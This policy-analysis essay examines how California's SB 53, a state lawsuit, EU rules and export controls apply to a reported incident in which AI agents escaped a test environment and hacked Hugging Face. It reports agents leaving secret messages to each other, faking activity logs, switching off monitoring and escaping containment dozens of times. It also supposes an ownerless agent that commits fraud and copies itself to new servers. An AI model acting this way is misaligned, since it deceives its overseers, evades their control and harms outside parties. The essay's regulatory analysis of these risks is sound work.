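| Someone steals, alters or gets access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | Almost certainly not |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody appears to have been hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to produce such behaviour | Arguable |

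The best explanation is the narrow definition of an incident, because three of the four kinds require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the known damage was much smaller. Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

A weaker explanation is that OpenAI was running a safety evaluation, which the law expressly excludes, according to KQED. The exclusion appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the models were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The state would also have had to argue that this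 deception showed a higher risk of a catastrophe, such as an attack that does more than $1 billion in damage. The state therefore had an argument for demanding a report, but not a certain one.

SB 53's duty to report incidents doesn't depend on whether a model is on sale, and the state's reporting form has to ask whether the incident involved internal use. This counts against another explanation, that the law doesn't cover models still in testing. The law may not cover a model partway through training, because a model isn't a "frontier model" until its developer has used more than 10^26 operations on it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was well beyond that stage, since OpenAI had already given partners access to GPT-5.6 in June.

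The compute threshold could also explain it. Developers have to report only incidents that involve frontier models, though the statute encourages them to report others. If every model in the attack took less than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack even if people had died. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has blamed this threshold, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the models' training compute. Lowering the threshold would not have been enough on its own, because the incident would still have had to fit one of the four categories.

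Besides reporting incidents, a large developer must follow its own safety framework under SB 53, including for risks from internal use. A watchdog group alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, but OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The state does not appear to have sought a penalty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, and the law does not require an independent audit to check.

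### Proposals to fix the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such incidents would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

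This would cover the Hugging Face break-in if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and the definition might not cover agents that do only that. An agent that takes over its developer's research computers may be more dangerous than one that reads a stranger's files, so lawmakers have good reason to write a broader definition.

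Better monitoring is expensive. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), points out that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. That is a reason to look closely at OpenAI's request for more regulation, but a small developer could do just as much damage as a large one if it tests a model skilled at hacking without monitoring it.

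State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because there were several ways to trigger it. He may be right, and yearly audits might have exposed the weak test environment earlier. But SB 1047 also applied only to the largest models, one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing it, so its size threshold could have caused the same problem.

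Newsom has since moved towards Wiener's position. On 18 September he told state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, ways to require outside evaluators and a "kill switch" and to make developers report more kinds of loss of control (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order did not itself change what companies have to do.

SB 53 was mainly meant to give the state evidence about AI risks that lawmakers could use to write better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, calls this approach a critical first step but says California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The July case fell short of that standard because officials depended on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish.

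### What California's lawsuit can do

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has turned to older and much broader laws. His complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. Neither has a compute threshold or a list of reportable incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

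The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to Xinhua, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count many more violations, such as one for every customer that OpenAI misled. Even so, a court order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

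OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. If their tests were just as careless, that would be a good reason to sue them too, but a weak defence for OpenAI.

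California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A law requiring developers to report every loss of control would have prevented much of this dispute.

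Other states could also rely on general laws. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in and warned that it might have violated state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). General laws can cover an incident that nobody foresaw. But a developer can't tell in advance how much monitoring a court will consider adequate, and the state usually sues after the damage is done.

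### The EU's first months

The European Commission has stronger powers than California, but it has barely used them in public. Since August, it has opened complaint channels and drafted procedural rules, but it does not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or any other enforcement action. Its technical discussions with developers are mostly private, so it may have persuaded some of them to make changes that outsiders can't see.

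It can take enforcement action against a developer solely for refusing an information request, giving inaccurate answers or denying access to a model, according to Wilson Sonsini. This power would have helped California. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, which is large enough to make refusing to cooperate a poor strategy.

The AI Act generally applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market, and its duties continue during later tests. It is less clear how far the Act would cover another break-in like July's if the model responsible were unreleased. The July attack also happened about three weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules.

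### Models that never leave the company

Models that a developer uses only for its own work are the hardest to supervise. SB 53 covers some of the risk by requiring large developers to send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state. But the developer writes the assessment, chooses what to put in the summary, and can replace the normal three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so independent researchers can't check them.

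Employees may be the first to notice a problem. SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an agent switch off its monitoring would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Outsiders learned of the July attack because the agents broke into another company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, only OpenAI could have reported them. Mission Local notes that OpenAI let outside investigators look at only 18 days of activity, and that the investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

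Internal use is therefore the most awkward case for people who want to regulate companies, because a regulator needs information that only the company has. They can still argue that a law can require the company to admit inspectors, because it has an address, staff and money. The permanent examiners ARI proposes would be a reasonable way to do this. Testing each model before release would come too late, and limits on chips would not reveal what an agent was doing inside the company.

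### Foreign developers

A regulator may be unable to enforce a limit against a foreign developer. California's SB 53 makes no exception for companies abroad, and it counts publishing a model's weights as deployment. A Chinese developer that published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore have to publish a transparency report. If it ignored the law, California's attorney general could sue but might find no assets from which to collect a penalty.

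The US government faced a similar problem in July. On the 16th the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which even sceptics rated about as good as the best public models from early 2026. Six days later White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, using export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened Moonshot with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed companies. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that both complaints are about how Moonshot got access to American models and chips, not its decision to publish the weights.

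Kimi K3 is a hard case for supporters of chip controls because it came out nearly four years after the first controls on China. They can reply that Moonshot might have built a better model, or built it sooner, if it could have bought chips freely. The November rule on remote access also covers the route through Thailand that Kratsios described. Stout thinks the controls are expensive, only slow China down, and encourage it to develop its own chips. Both sides could be right, because a control can slow a rival for several years and still give it a reason to replace its suppliers.

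### Copies that people have already downloaded

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not stop an American from downloading Kimi K3. The list restricts exports to Moonshot, and American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can get for free. Stout adds that the president's emergency economic powers exempt "informational materials", which courts relied on in 2020 to block parts of the government's restrictions on TikTok. Even if a ban survived in court, people could keep copies on their own computers.

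Stout would put more responsibility on companies that sell access to models, since they have the best chance of catching a rival distilling their models. This is a sensible way to protect the next model, but it does nothing about Kimi K3. Stout doesn't want to suppress open models anyway, because cheap local ones could help protect billions of devices against hackers.

Another approach is to limit who may use the model. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open models by American firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this use a security risk that would take years to undo, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to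 develop American alternatives.

The government could enforce such a ban fairly well against a defence contractor, which wants to keep its contracts and could face prosecution for lying about its software. A contractor that had fine-tuned the model and renamed it would be harder to catch. The ban would not apply to a holiday rental site with no government work, and a criminal would ignore it. So the ban could keep Chinese models out of important systems, but it would do very little to stop people from misusing them.

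Open weights are the worst case for people who want to limit models directly. They reply that governments should decide before the weights are published, while a single decision still covers every copy. This works for an American developer that will obey the decision, but the US government can't make that decision for a company in Beijing. Wiener similarly says "the genie is out of the bottle" because so many open models, including foreign ones, are already available.

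### Agents with nobody to sue

Suppose someone downloads open weights, rents a server with a stolen card and tells an agent to earn money by fraud. The person then disappears, and the agent keeps paying for its server out of the proceeds. The agent has no principal a court can find. The model's developer may be abroad and may never have known the agent existed.

A registration rule would help only if the sites and banks the agent dealt with refused unregistered customers. A law aimed at AI companies could penalise only the developer, and perhaps not even them. But the agent still has to run on a computer that somebody owns. If police traced it to a cloud company, the company could switch off the server within minutes, although the agent might already have copied itself to another server.

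Supporters of limits on each agent can cite Hugging Face, which stopped hundreds of attacking agents before anyone knew whose they were. A bank can likewise freeze an account without finding its owner. These limits protect whoever applies them, but an agent that one company turns away can try another. They would work much better if companies shared warnings quickly, as banks do with stolen cards.

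An agent that runs on its owner's hardware and needs neither money nor anyone else's permission would escape nearly all of these limits. If it attacked other systems, it would still have to get past their security. If it only helped its owner design a weapon, outsiders might have nothing to notice. The remaining options would be to prevent the release of weights with that ability or to control the materials needed for the weapon.

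### Records that could settle the argument

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary lists only a handful, after a period in which OpenAI alone lost control of agents more than 80 times, the current definition will be hard to defend. If it lists many, companies may have interpreted the law more generously than Snow did.

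The lawsuit could test whether general laws are enough. OpenAI's files might show when its staff first knew that agents were escaping, a question the outside investigators agreed not to examine. A court order within a few months, followed by far fewer escapes, would strengthen the argument for relying on existing law. If the lawsuit takes three years, OpenAI will probably have trained several more generations of models by the time it ends, and the argument for a regulator that can act during testing will be much stronger.

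For foreign models, researchers could track how many American firms use Kimi K3 before and after any sanctions or contract ban, and find out which chips Moonshot uses for its next model. If Moonshot still rents restricted chips abroad after the November rule takes full effect in February, the rule has a loophole. If it switches to Chinese chips and falls further behind, the controls are probably having an effect.

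A single public log of serious breaches under every kind of limit would help most. Each entry would record when the breach began, who noticed it, who stopped it and any penalty imposed. The entry for July would show that the victim noticed the attack and stopped it after about two and a half days, that the state sued four months later, and that no court has yet imposed a penalty. Fifty such entries would show which enforcers act in time to stop a breach and which only sue afterwards.
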